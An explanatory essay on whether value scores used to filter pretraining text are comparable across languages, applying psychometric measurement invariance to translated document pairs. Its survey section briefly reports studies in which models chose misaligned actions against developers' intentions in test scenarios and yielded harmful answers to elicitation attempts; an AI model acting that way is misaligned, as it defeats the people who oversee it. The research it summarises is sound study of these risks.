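# Do value scores for documents mean the same thing in different languages? Testing with translated pairs

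## How documents are scored for values, and where language enters

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its development. It processes hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and learns to predict each next one. A shorter stage, post-training, then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but can refuse some. Developers have long removed pages with obscene words or from unwanted sites before pretraining, and in recent years many have also used automatic scorers to rank the remaining pages for quality. Some researchers now propose scoring pages for values too. A value score is a number for how far a document expresses or supports the values in a written rubric, and developers could use it to choose which pages a model learns from.

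Researchers built most existing scorers on English text, but many of the models trained on the filtered text have to work in dozens of languages. A Korean page and an English page that both score 4 may not support the same values to the same degree. If they don't, a filter that relies on the score selects partly by language. One way to check is to compare a document's score with its translation's, though a difference can have several causes.

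### From a rubric to a filtered corpus

The usual procedure for scoring documents on ethical values comes from work on educational text. The *FineWeb* report from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, introduced FineWeb-Edu, a selection of web pages with high automatic scores for educational value. Models trained on it did better on exam-like benchmarks than models trained on other open web datasets. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) say this approach has been the dominant way to filter pretraining text with a model since 2024.

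Scoring starts with a rubric, a set of instructions with a scale and a description of each level. A large language model reads a sample of ten thousand to a few million documents and scores each one under the rubric. Running that model over billions of documents would cost too much, so the developer trains a small classifier to imitate its scores and runs the classifier on everything. The classifier usually works from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. Once every document has a score, the developer can remove the worst documents, keep only the best, or repeat the good ones so that the model being trained sees them several times. Each document's final score is therefore a small model's estimate of the score the large model would have given it. Either model may handle one language better than another.

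In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored a corpus in this way for safety, which is close to values. Their scale runs from 0 to 5, with higher numbers for worse text. A page that scores 0 suits any audience, including children. Mild profanity or a passing reference to alcohol scores 1, minor personal insults 2, stereotypes about social groups 3, slurs or extremist beliefs 4, and hate speech or instructions for crimes 5. The scorer assigns the highest level that applies rather than adding up points. Some levels depend on local judgement. A brief, indirect mention of religious or political belief is enough for a 2, and what counts as mild profanity varies across languages.

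Maini and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score a sample of FineWeb pages with this rubric. For the full corpus they used two cheaper scorers: a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, prompted with the same rubric, and an English embedding model fine-tuned on the sample. They gave each page the higher of the two scores because they cared more about catching unsafe pages than about avoiding false alarms. Even so, they rejected some other candidate scorers for raising too many false alarms. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, gave a 4 to a cheerful article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

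Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had a similar difficulty with a different scheme in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. Their rubric sorts web pages into safe, topical (the page discusses a harm) and toxic (the page promotes it). GPT-4 Omni labelled three million pages under this rubric, and the team trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on a selection of them. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-4 Omni caught 79% of the toxic pages, while Google's Gemma 2 27B caught 23% with the same prompt. A score therefore depends on both the rubric and the model that applies it, so a comparison between languages has to use the same rubric and model throughout.

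Neither scale is a full values rubric. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes a method that comes closer. It would place each document on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's map of basic human values, which include security, tradition and benevolence. It would then keep the documents near a target position on the map and remove some of those that reinforce the unwanted orientation. The paper proposes this only for cases where less resource-intensive ways of changing a model's values have failed.

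### Why select pretraining text for values

The motive is a suspicion that post-training changes a model only superficially, so dispositions from pretraining show through later. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, a two-stage keyword blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The remaining two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, roughly 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations.

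Tice and colleagues then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned with its developers' intentions and one misaligned, and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. The model trained on ordinary text did so 45% of the time, the model trained on text with AI discussion removed 31%, the model with badly behaved AIs added to its text 51%, and the model with well-behaved AIs added 9%. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the test questions, which could have lowered the last figure, but on 1,503 further questions with no matching documents the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%. After post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were still 34% for ordinary text and 9% for the text with well-behaved AIs.

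The study filtered documents by keyword and got its large gain from added text, and it used no value scores for either. It supports the premise that pretraining text can change a model's later choices, but nobody yet knows whether a scorer could find equally useful documents among ordinary web pages.

OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, found limits to this premise. It took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, trained it further on Tice and colleagues' documents, and then gave it reasoning training. The expected differences appeared on the original questions but were smaller. On chat tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs mostly scored about the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones, and on tests where the model acts as an agent, there was no average difference. The follow-up used far fewer tokens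 of these documents, about 340 million compared with more than 5 billion in the original study, and added them only after pretraining. Its results are therefore stronger evidence against a small, late version of the method than against the original.

Filtering by a score has a weaker record than adding text. In the *Safety Pretraining* experiments, after harmless fine-tuning on maths problems, attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 43.8% of the time with a model trained only on pages with a score of 0, compared with 38.8% for one trained on everything. The rate fell when Maini and colleagues put the unsafe material back in another form. Rewriting the milder pages as careful explanations brought it to 33.6%, turning the worst pages into refusals brought it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons brought it to 20.0%. Timing also seems to matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions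 During Pretraining?* (2026) found benefits from starting such interventions at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through, so the scores have to be right early.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reused the *Safety Pretraining* classifier to score about 500 million documents. One model did not learn from pages that scored 3 or more, which held 5.5% of the tokens. Other models trained on those pages, with short first-person moral reflections inserted into them and into a matching sample of harmless pages. The model that saw these reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas. The filtered model favoured learning and creativity, as did the model trained with neither filtering nor reflections.

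Two other studies suggest why deleting pages might work less well than hoped. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding text from the forum 4chan made the raw model more toxic, but that once steered away from toxicity, the model was less toxic than one steered the same way but trained without that text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats durably kept that knowledge out of a model, and suggested that filtering works better for precise knowledge found in a small set of documents than for general tendencies such as toxicity. A value score may therefore be more useful for choosing which pages to rewrite, annotate or repeat than which to delete. An error that depends on language would do harm in any of these uses.

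### An invented page and its scores

Take a short web text on caring for an ageing parent. The text and all its scores are invented.

> My mother is eighty-three and moved in with us in March. She told the doctor she had stopped driving. She hadn't, so I rang to tell him, and then I hid the keys. My brother thinks a son has no business doing that to his mother. Maybe he's right. The AI on her phone reminds her about her pills and is more patient with her than I am. Yesterday I called her a stubborn old goat, and she laughed.

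A rubric with five criteria, each scored from 0 to 5, might give this:

| Criterion | What a high score means | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Care | The text treats looking after others as important | 5 |
| Honesty | The text treats telling the truth as right | 4 |
| Respect for authority | The text treats deference to parents, doctors or officials as right | 3 |
| Depiction of AI | The text shows AI systems behaving helpfully and safely | 4 |
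| Abusive language | The text contains insults or slurs (high is bad) | 1 |

The value score is the average of the five criteria, with the last one reversed so that 1 becomes 4. This page scores 4.0. If the developer keeps pages that score 4.0 or above, it just qualifies, but one point less on any of the first four criteria would lower its score to 3.8 and exclude it.

Now suppose the same text exists in Korean. The two versions form a translated pair, and score drift is any change in score between them when the content is meant to stay the same. Korean grammar requires the son to choose how deferentially to speak of his mother, while English grammar does not, and a scorer might take the polite forms as respect for authority. The phrase "old goat" might also sound ruder or milder in Korean. A one-point change on either criterion moves the average by 0.2, which could matter for a document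 near the threshold.

### Three routes for a page that is not in English

The developer can score the Korean text without translating it. Idahl and colleagues do this with small language models that label documents in 57 languages on 18 properties, including content safety, which has five levels. Their rubric of about 8,000 words includes guidance on judging register in languages with formal politeness systems, such as Japanese and Korean. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model from Switzerland, describes a toxicity filter that also works on the original text, in nine languages. The filter uses a separate small classifier for each language and removes the 5% of documents in that language with the highest toxicity scores, so it never compares scores across languages.

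Another method is to translate the page into English and score the translation. This lets the scorer work in a familiar language but introduces the translator's errors and habits. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that, for toxicity, the best combination of translation system and English classifier outperformed the best classifier applied directly to the original in 13 of 16 languages. That comparison measured how well each method separates toxic from harmless text within a language. A method can do this well and still give Korean pages consistently higher scores than English ones.

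Translation also takes a lot of computing time. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that translating some 5 million documents, a 0.1% sample of web text in 100 languages, took about 750 hours on H100 graphics processors. At that rate the whole collection would take around 750,000 hours, more than 35 times what Tice and colleagues used to train each of their models. The paper therefore uses a third method, in which English classifiers score the translated sample and those scores become the training labels for a multilingual classifier, which can then score pages without translating them. The paper's classifiers measure quality, but the method does not depend on that. It could also transfer value scores to other languages, along with any peculiarities of the English scorer.

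### Which scorers the evidence covers

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored web documents and their translations on a values rubric and compared the results. The available evidence concerns related scorers: language models prompted to judge a text, reward models (which learn to predict the answers people prefer), moral-content and toxicity classifiers, and scorers of educational or general text quality. Deciding how far this evidence applies to value scores for web pages takes judgement.

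Several studies are closely related. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, had 17 language models judge whether the values in 4,750 question-and-answer texts in 14 languages were appropriate, and found marked differences in accuracy between languages. But they gathered the texts separately for each language, so low accuracy in one language may only mean that its texts were harder. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) uses translations, and describes a model that condemned some parents' ultimatum in English but sided with the parents in Chinese. That model was judging what people did in a dilemma, which is a different task from scoring what a document endorses.

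Two more studies deal with coding texts for moral content. Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, had language models decide whether texts translated from English into European Portuguese took a moral stance on authority. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) examines how well moral labels hold up when a machine translates the text. The closest match in design may be *MegaWika 2* (2025), which used language models to rate the quality of web sources both in the original language and in English translation. The ratings agreed with human ratings about equally well in both cases. But agreement was measured by correlation, which would not change if every translated page had scored a full point lower.

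## What "the same score" means: levels of measurement invariance

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone scored web pages. They gave one test to men and women, or a translated questionnaire to people in two countries, and had to decide whether a gap in scores was a gap in the thing they wanted to measure. The definition they still use comes from the Dutch psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh, who published it in 1989. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, built much of the later vocabulary on it. For documents and languages it becomes:

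P(score | value content, language) = P(score | value content)

The vertical bar means "given". Value content is how far a document really supports the values in the rubric, and nobody can observe it directly. Among documents with the same value content, knowing the language should not help predict the score. If the scorer is invariant, Korean pages and English pages with a value content of exactly 3 have the same average score, the same spread, and the same share of 4s and 5s. One page with a value content of 3 might still score 3.2 and another 3.9, as long as each score is equally common in both languages.

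Meredith also warned that invariance can depend on how researchers define the groups. A test that works the same way for men and women may not do so once researchers split each sex by age. Similarly, a scorer could work the same way for English and Korean overall, yet score Korean forum posts too high and Korean news articles too low. Invariance found on one mix of pages may therefore not hold for another.

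### Intercepts and loadings

The definition allows any relation between value content and score. To test it, researchers usually assume a straight line:

score = intercept + loading × value content + error

The intercept is the average score of a document with no value content. The loading is the number of points the score rises for each unit of value content. The error is everything else that affects the score, including random variation between runs and features of the document other than its value content. All three can differ by language. If the rubric has several criteria, each has its own intercept, loading and error.

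Suppose English has an intercept of 0.5 and a loading of 1.0. Language B has 0.9 and 1.0, and Language C has 0.9 and 0.8. All these numbers are invented. Leaving out the error, documents would score as follows:

| Value content | English | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

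Every page in Language B scores 0.4 points higher than an English page with the same content, so a page that would score 2.5 in English scores 2.9 in Language B. If a developer keeps pages that score at least 4.0, an English page needs a value content of 3.5, while a page in Language B needs only 3.1. Subtracting 0.4 from every Language B score would fix this.

Language C is harder to diagnose because its scores agree with English at a value content of 2, so a developer who tested only middling pages would find no problem. Its pages score too high below that point and too low above it, so subtracting a constant can't correct both errors. To reach 4.0, a page in Language C needs a value content of almost 3.9. A filter that instead removes pages scoring below 1.5 would err in the other direction, discarding English pages with a value content under 1.0 but Language C pages only under 0.75.

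The straight line is only an approximation, because real scales have limits. On a scale from 0 to 5, a page in Language B with a value content of 4.5 cannot score the 5.4 that the formula gives. Meredith described how fitting straight lines to a curve can mislead. Suppose scores flatten near the top in the same way in every language. If one language has more pages near the top, its fitted line will be less steep, so it will seem to have a lower loading even though the scorer treats the languages identically.

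### The four levels

Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the one before. The table follows a review by Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, with languages in place of countries.

| Level | What must be equal across languages | What a developer may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria measure the underlying quantity | Nothing yet |
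| Metric | The above, plus loadings | How strongly value content varies with something else, such as page length |
| Scalar | The above, plus intercepts | The above, plus average value content |
| Strict | The above, plus error spread | The same as for scalar |

Metric invariance gives two groups the same unit, and scalar invariance gives them the same zero point (Lai, Kwok and colleagues, 2017, *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy*). English and Language B are like Celsius and kelvin, which share a unit but have different zeros. English and Language C are like Celsius and Fahrenheit, which share neither. If news articles score 0.6 points higher than forum posts in both English and Language B, the gap in value content is the same in both languages. In Language C, a gap of 0.6 points stands for 0.75 units of value content.

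Meredith called strict invariance essential for practical users of tests, including employers and universities that choose individual applicants. If scores are noisier in one group, equally qualified applicants have different chances of selection. The same argument applies to a filter, which chooses individual pages, even though the table shows no gain for a developer from the strict level. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies don't test for strict invariance, but they have in mind researchers who compare the averages of whole countries.

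Suppose an invented Language D has the same intercept and loading as English, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with 0.5 in English. With a global cut-off (one threshold for every language) of 4.0, a page with a value content of 3 passes 16% of the time in English and 31% of the time in Language D. A page with a value content of 4 passes 84% of the time in English and 69% in Language D. The extra noise lets more weak pages pass and fewer strong ones. Weak pages usually outnumber strong ones, so the noisier language keeps more pages overall. If value content follows a bell curve in both languages, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the filter keeps 19% of English pages and 24% of those in Language D. A global cut-off treats pages alike on average only if languages have equal intercepts and loadings. Languages with the same value content also need equal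 error spread to keep the same share of pages.

To find out which level holds, researchers fit a model to both groups, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and check how much worse the fit becomes at each step. By a common rule, a level holds if the comparative fit index (CFI) falls by no more than about 0.01. The older chi-square test is so sensitive to sample size that with millions of web pages it would reject almost any claim of equality. The choice of measure seems to affect the result, since Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in a review of psychological research titled *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that studies reporting alternatives to chi-square also tended to report higher levels of invariance. For a filter, a difference in points on the rubric's own scale is probably more useful than any index of fit, because the developer can compare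 it directly with a cut-off.

### Rankings, repeatability and real differences

Several other properties of a scorer are easy to confuse with invariance. Suppose three invented pages have value contents of 1.2, 2.7 and 3.4, and score 1.7, 3.2 and 3.9 in English and 2.1, 3.6 and 4.3 in Language B. Every Language B score is 0.4 higher, so the ranking is the same in both languages. A per-language quota, which keeps the same top share of pages in each language, would therefore choose the same page from both sets. But with a global cut-off of 4.0, one page passes in Language B and none in English.

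The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1.0. It is also 1.0 between English and Language C, where the pages score 1.86, 3.06 and 3.62, because changing the unit or the zero point doesn't affect the correlation. A scorer can therefore rank pages accurately in each language, and produce scores that correlate highly between languages, while failing both metric and scalar invariance. When scores contain error, a low loading does make rankings worse, because value content then accounts for less of the variation in scores, but a constant shift still doesn't change the rankings.

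Repeatability is different from invariance. If a scorer gives the same page in Language B a 2.9 on every run, the score is perfectly repeatable but still 0.4 too high. Scores that vary from run to run can be invariant if they have the same average and spread in every language.

Some scorers may be measuring how a page compares with others in its own language. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF* (DIF, or differential item functioning, means that a question works differently in different groups), imagined a questionnaire for estimating people's height that includes the item "I would do well on a basketball team." A woman of 5.8 feet may agree because she is tall for a woman, while a man of the same height disagrees because he is short for a man. The item is biased as a measure of height in feet, but it could be an unbiased measure of height relative to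 one's own sex. In the same way, a language model might score the politeness of a Korean page by what is usual in Korean. Its scores could then suit a per-language quota but not a global cut-off. The paper showed that when groups differ in the average or spread of what a test measures, an item that is unbiased in the relative sense is biased in the absolute one. A developer may therefore have to choose between relative and absolute scores, and that choice depends partly on values.

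Languages can also differ in what people write in them. Suppose English pages average 2.5 and pages in Language B average 2.9. The average value content might be 2.0 in both languages, with the higher intercept in Language B producing the gap. Or the scorer might be invariant, with an intercept of 0.5 in both languages, and the average value content in Language B might be 2.4. Equal average scores can also hide a real difference. If pages in Language B had an average value content of 1.6, the higher intercept would raise their average score to 2.5, the same as in English. These cases cannot be distinguished using average scores from two ordinary collections of web pages. Psychometricians call a score gap that comes from real differences "impact", to distinguish it from bias.

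An invariant scorer can still have different error rates in different languages. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, studied groups with different averages but the same spread. An invariant test with one cut-off then selects a larger share of the qualified people in the group with the higher average, and rejects a larger share of the unqualified people in the group with the lower average. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected and generalised these results.

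Unequal error rates don't prove that a scorer depends on language, because borderline pages are harder to classify and one language may have more of them than another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer wants pages with a value content of at least 3.5 and uses a scorer that has the English intercept, loading and error spread in every language. With a cut-off score of 4.0, a page with a value content of 4.2 passes 92% of the time, and a page with 3.6 passes 58% of the time. If four fifths of the pages worth keeping in one language are at 4.2 and the rest are at 3.6, the filter keeps 85% of them. In a language with the opposite proportions, it keeps 65%.

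### Why documents are easier to test than people

Nearly all the methods above were designed for people who take a test once, in one language. In *Analysis of Differential Item Functioning in Translated Assessment Instruments*, Budgell, Raju and Quartetti (1995) worked with numerical and reasoning tests that the Canadian government used in English and French. They drew four groups of 1,000 people, two that had taken the English version and two that had taken the French. Each person had taken the test only in their native language, in a part of Canada where that language was dominant. A difference between an English and a French group could come from the translation or from the people, so the researchers had to use the test questions to put the groups on a common scale.

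This procedure is partly circular. *Bias in Measurement Instruments. Fair Tests* (Gómez-Benito, Hidalgo and Guilera, 2010) explains that researchers who want to compare people of equal ability often have only the total score to match them by, and that total includes the suspect questions. Researchers can remove those questions and match again, which helps when only a few are faulty. It doesn't help when every question has become easier by the same amount, because the group that took the easier version looks more able.

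A document, unlike most people, can take the test in both languages. For a translated pair in English and Language B, the developer can subtract one score from the other:

score in B − score in English = difference in intercepts + (difference in loadings × value content) + difference in errors

If the translation preserves the value content, real differences between what people write in the two languages don't affect the comparison. With the invented numbers, the average score difference for Language B is 0.4, whichever pages the developer chooses. For Language C, the difference is 0.4 for a page with no value content, zero at a value content of 2, and −0.4 at 4. A difference that is constant across weak and strong pages suggests that the intercept varies between languages, while one that changes with value content suggests that the loading does.

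The developer still needs some estimate of value content to tell weak pages from strong ones, and the English score alone is a poor choice. Very high English scores are partly due to errors that happened to raise them. The translations of those pages will tend to score lower even if the scorer is invariant, which looks like a lower loading. The average of the two scores, or a rating from bilingual readers, is less prone to this problem.

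Documents have two more advantages. A person who takes a test twice may remember the first attempt, but a language model that scores the two versions in separate sessions cannot remember one while scoring the other. Cross-national surveys also translate the questionnaire, whereas with documents the rubric can stay in English while the text changes language, so a bad translation of the rubric cannot cause the drift.

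### Partial and approximate invariance

Meredith called exact invariance an idealisation that nobody can conclusively establish in practice, and Leitgöb and colleagues say that survey data seldom support full invariance. Researchers have developed two ways to work with less than full invariance.

Under partial invariance, some criteria work identically in both languages and others don't. Methodologists have suggested that two questions with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough to compare the averages of two groups. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found two insufficient, and a more recent simulation that found two sufficient under various conditions. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of the tests they reviewed.

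But this applies to averages that researchers estimate with a statistical model, which gives each faulty question its own intercept or loading. A filter normally takes a plain average of the criteria, without this correction. Suppose a rubric has five criteria and three of them are invariant. If the fourth gives pages in Language B one point too many and the fifth gives them half a point too many, their value score is 0.3 points too high. Three sound criteria are enough to reveal the problem, but the developer still has to correct or drop the other two. Lai and colleagues recommend judging partial invariance by its effect on who passes the cut-off. The effect may be small, because errors in different questions can cancel out.

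Approximate invariance allows small differences between groups instead of requiring exact equality. Its Bayesian form uses a prior that centers these differences on zero with a small variance, such as 0.01. This is a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of the differences are expected to be within 0.2 of zero. A related method, alignment, assumes that most intercepts and loadings are equal but a few may differ a lot, and looks for the solution with the least non-invariance. Both methods are suitable for large numbers of groups, such as the 57 languages covered by Idahl and colleagues' labels.

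Neither method handles a consistent drift well. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, the Bayesian method pulls a strongly deviating value towards the average of the groups, which understates the deviation and distorts the sound values. Alignment attributes differences in scores mainly to differences in the underlying quantity. If every criterion gave pages in Language B an extra 0.4 points, alignment would probably treat the extra points as greater value content. Scoring the same pages in both languages would expose the error, provided that translation preserved their value content.

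### When the criteria only add up to an index

The four levels assume that all the criteria reflect one underlying quantity, as several thermometers reflect one temperature. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, distinguishes reflective measures like these from formative ones by causal direction. In a reflective measure the underlying quantity causes the scores, while in a formative measure the components make up the quantity. A household's wealth, for example, is the sum of its house, savings and car, which need not rise and fall together.

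A values rubric could be either. If its criteria cover cruelty, threats and contempt, they may all reflect a general hostility in the text. The invented rubric for the page about the ageing parent looks more like an index, because a page can praise honesty, insult everyone and never mention AI. The average of its five criteria is a summary the developer chose, and it may not reflect any single property of the text.

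This affects how to test for invariance. *Assessing the cross-national invariance of formative measures* (Diamantopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2010) pointed out that the available methods all assumed reflective measures, and proposed separate kinds of invariance for formative ones. A standard test of configural invariance checks whether the scores vary together as they would if they had a shared cause, so an index can fail it without being flawed.

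For an index, Mellenbergh's definition can apply to each criterion separately. For example, among pages that express the same amount of care, the care score should not depend on language. If this holds for every criterion, and the errors behave alike and the weights are the same in both languages, then the total is invariant too. The list of criteria also has to suit both languages. A rubric developed on English pages might omit something that Korean pages often express, and comparing the existing criteria would not reveal the gap.

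Totals can also hide errors. Suppose the polite verb forms in the Korean version of the page about the parent add a point for respect for authority, and "old goat" adds a point for abusive language, which counts in reverse. The two changes cancel, and the Korean page scores 4.0, like the English one. A Korean page with the same polite forms but no insult would score 0.2 more than its English translation. A developer who compared only totals might pass the scorer on the first page and be puzzled by the second. Comparing scores on each criterion would reveal both changes, whether or not the criteria share an underlying quantity.

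## What a translated pair holds fixed and what it lets vary

Comparing a page with its translation tests the scorer only if both have the same value content. Translators seldom preserve that content perfectly, so a difference in score may come from the translation rather than the scorer. With a few additions to the comparison, a developer can estimate how much each contributes.

### The basic test

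The developer chooses documents from every genre the filter will handle and every part of the score range, because drift may vary with genre and score. A person or a machine translates each document whole, since tone often depends on earlier sentences. The same scorer then rates the two versions in separate sessions, with the same rubric and settings, and the developer subtracts one score from the other.

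Suppose five pages score 1.2, 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.6 in English and 1.8, 2.6, 3.0, 3.8 and 4.2 in Korean (all invented). The mean drift is only 0.12, but one page gains 0.6 points and another loses 0.4. The standard deviation of the differences, about 0.36, measures this spread. The lowest page gains the most and the highest page loses, which could mean that Korean has a lower loading. The developer should report the mean, the spread and how drift changes with the average of a page's two scores.

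In *MuRating*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked how drift varies along the scale of a text-quality scorer. They had GPT-4o score parallel documents, averaged 20 scorings for each point, and plotted the scores in one language against those in another. If language made no difference, every point would lie on the diagonal. The points were furthest from it for documents scoring between 3 and 6. This may be partly because scores near the ends of a scale have less room to move.

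Pairing can change the size of a measured difference. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), ratings in two conditions differed by 0.55 points when the analysis treated them as independent, but by 0.07 when it paired them. Pairing removed differences between raters in that study, and for a value scorer it would remove differences between pages.

### How many pairs to score

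The number of pairs depends on how variable the differences are and how small a shift matters:

pairs needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of differences ÷ smallest shift to detect)²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the developer needs about 500 pairs to detect a mean shift of 0.1. A shift of 0.1 would result if, for example, half the pages gained one point on one of five criteria. Detecting a shift of 0.05 would take about 2,000 pairs.

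With unrelated pages, the same test would need about 2,260 documents in each language if scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 (also an invented figure). The formula assumes that pairs are independent, so 500 pages from ten websites would give less information than 500 pages from 500 websites.

A developer who finds no significant drift hasn't shown that there is none, because the sample may be too small to detect it. An equivalence test is a better way to show that drift is negligible. The developer chooses a margin in advance, say 0.1 points, and the scorer passes only if the data rule out a shift that large in either direction. With 500 pairs and an observed mean shift of 0.02, the 90% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08, so the scorer would pass. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* applied this test with margins of 3, 5 and 7 points and reached the same conclusion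 with each.

### Four parts of a difference

The drift in a translated pair has four possible parts:

drift = changed content + translationese + response to the language + scoring noise

Content can change in translation, as when the translator of the page about the ageing parent turns "stubborn old goat" into "stubborn old woman" or leaves out "Maybe he's right." An audit in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* found some softened tone and a few inverted meanings. Translationese is wording that marks a text as translated even when the meaning is intact. The scorer's response to the language is the score difference that would remain if a native writer had written the second version with exactly the same content. It includes the differences in intercept and loading that the developer wants to measure. Scoring noise is the variation in scores from one run to the next.

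Changed content can be hard to separate from translationese. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) discusses the film line "Why don't you go get some sleep?", which a character says kindly. GPT-5 translated it almost word for word, but in Swedish the question sounds less caring and more like a request for an explanation. A scorer that gave the Swedish version a lower care score would be responding to a real change in tone, even though every word has a counterpart.

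No single comparison separates all four parts, but each of these additions helps with at least one:

| Addition | What the developer compares | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated scoring | Several scores for the same text | Scoring noise |
| Professional translation | Human and machine translations of the same page | Machine errors and machine translationese |
| Several translation systems | Different machine translations of the same page | Habits of one system |
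| Both directions | Pages first written in English and pages first written in Korean | Response to the language |
| Round trip | The original English and the English that comes back | Translation effects without a change of language |
| Bilingual raters | Human scores for both versions | Changed content |

Random noise widens the spread of the differences without moving their mean. Suppose the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is also an invented figure. Noise then accounts for most of the variance in the earlier calculation, where the differences had a standard deviation of 0.8. Averaging 20 runs for each text, as in *MuRating*, would cut that standard deviation to about 0.4 and the number of pairs to about 130. That leaves fewer pairs to translate but takes about five times as many scoring runs. Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it picks the most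 probable answer each time, also removes most variation between runs, but the score can still change after a trivial edit.

Any consistent difference in score between two Korean versions of one page must come from the translation, since the language is the same. If a professional translation's score differs from the original's as much as a machine translation's does, machine errors are probably not the cause. Automatic measures of translation quality are a poor substitute for the professional translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers tended to prefer human translations of literature, but every automatic metric scored the machine translations higher. One of these metrics, a language-model judge, gave the machine translations an average of 0.996 and the human ones 0.920.

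Translating in both directions can separate the effect of translation from the effect of language. Suppose the Korean version scores 0.30 higher when pages are translated from English into Korean, and 0.10 higher when they are translated from Korean into English. If translation adds the same amount to a score in either direction, the language effect is the average of the two figures, 0.20, and the translation effect is half their difference, 0.10. That assumption is doubtful, since *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* reports that the models in its early trials translated better into English than out of it. The two sets of pages may also differ in value content, which would matter if the loadings differ.

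### What a round trip can miss

In a round trip, the developer translates an English page into Korean and back, then compares the result's score with the original's. Both texts are in English, so the scorer's response to Korean doesn't affect the comparison. The method also works for properties other than values. *ComplexityMT* (2026) sent texts through five translation systems and used three classifiers to estimate the reading level of the forward and back translations. The classifiers agreed to within one level about 90% of the time but exactly only a little more than half the time, so a one-level change after a round trip could easily be classifier error.

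*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used back-translation to check its scenarios. Most languages did well, but the Zulu texts kept noticeably fewer of the original words, although their meaning stayed fairly close. The study also compared a judge's scores for answers in the original language with its scores for their English translations. The scores were similar for most languages but differed somewhat for Zulu. This comparison used the overall distribution of scores, which could stay the same even if translation raised the scores of many answers and lowered the scores of as many others.

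A translation can be bad even if translating it back restores the original. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) gives a literal Spanish version of "That name doesn't ring a bell", *Ese nombre no toca una campana*. A literal translation back into English would restore the original sentence, but a Spanish scorer would have read nonsense about a name failing to ring an actual bell. Round trips are therefore better at detecting translation errors than at ruling them out.

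Bilingual raters can catch such cases by scoring pages in both languages with the rubric. Each rater scores only one version of a page, so that nobody is influenced by remembering an earlier score. If the human scores differ between versions as much as the automatic ones, the content has probably changed. If only the automatic scores differ, the scorer is the likelier cause. Human raters may also respond to the language itself. An insult can feel milder in a second language, for instance, so it helps to have native speakers of each.

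Careful instructions to the translator reduce the problem. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) used a model to translate 419 pairs of answers into Chinese and told it to preserve every error, because repairing the weaker answer would have spoiled the comparison. An automatic check for empty fields, large cuts in length and changed numbers flagged 19 items. For value scores, the equivalent instruction would be to keep insults, prejudice and bad advice as strong as in the original, though a model trained to be polite might not follow it.

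### Whether scorers favour translated wording

The linguist Martin Gellerstam coined "translationese" in 1986. In his standard example, which Kunz and colleagues repeat, English speakers say "a silly thing happened", while Swedes would more naturally say "something silly happened". A translator who keeps the noun produces correct Swedish that sounds slightly foreign. Even good translations, whether by humans or machines, have such traces. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can reliably tell translated text from native text and even identify the language it came from. A scorer could pick up the same cues.

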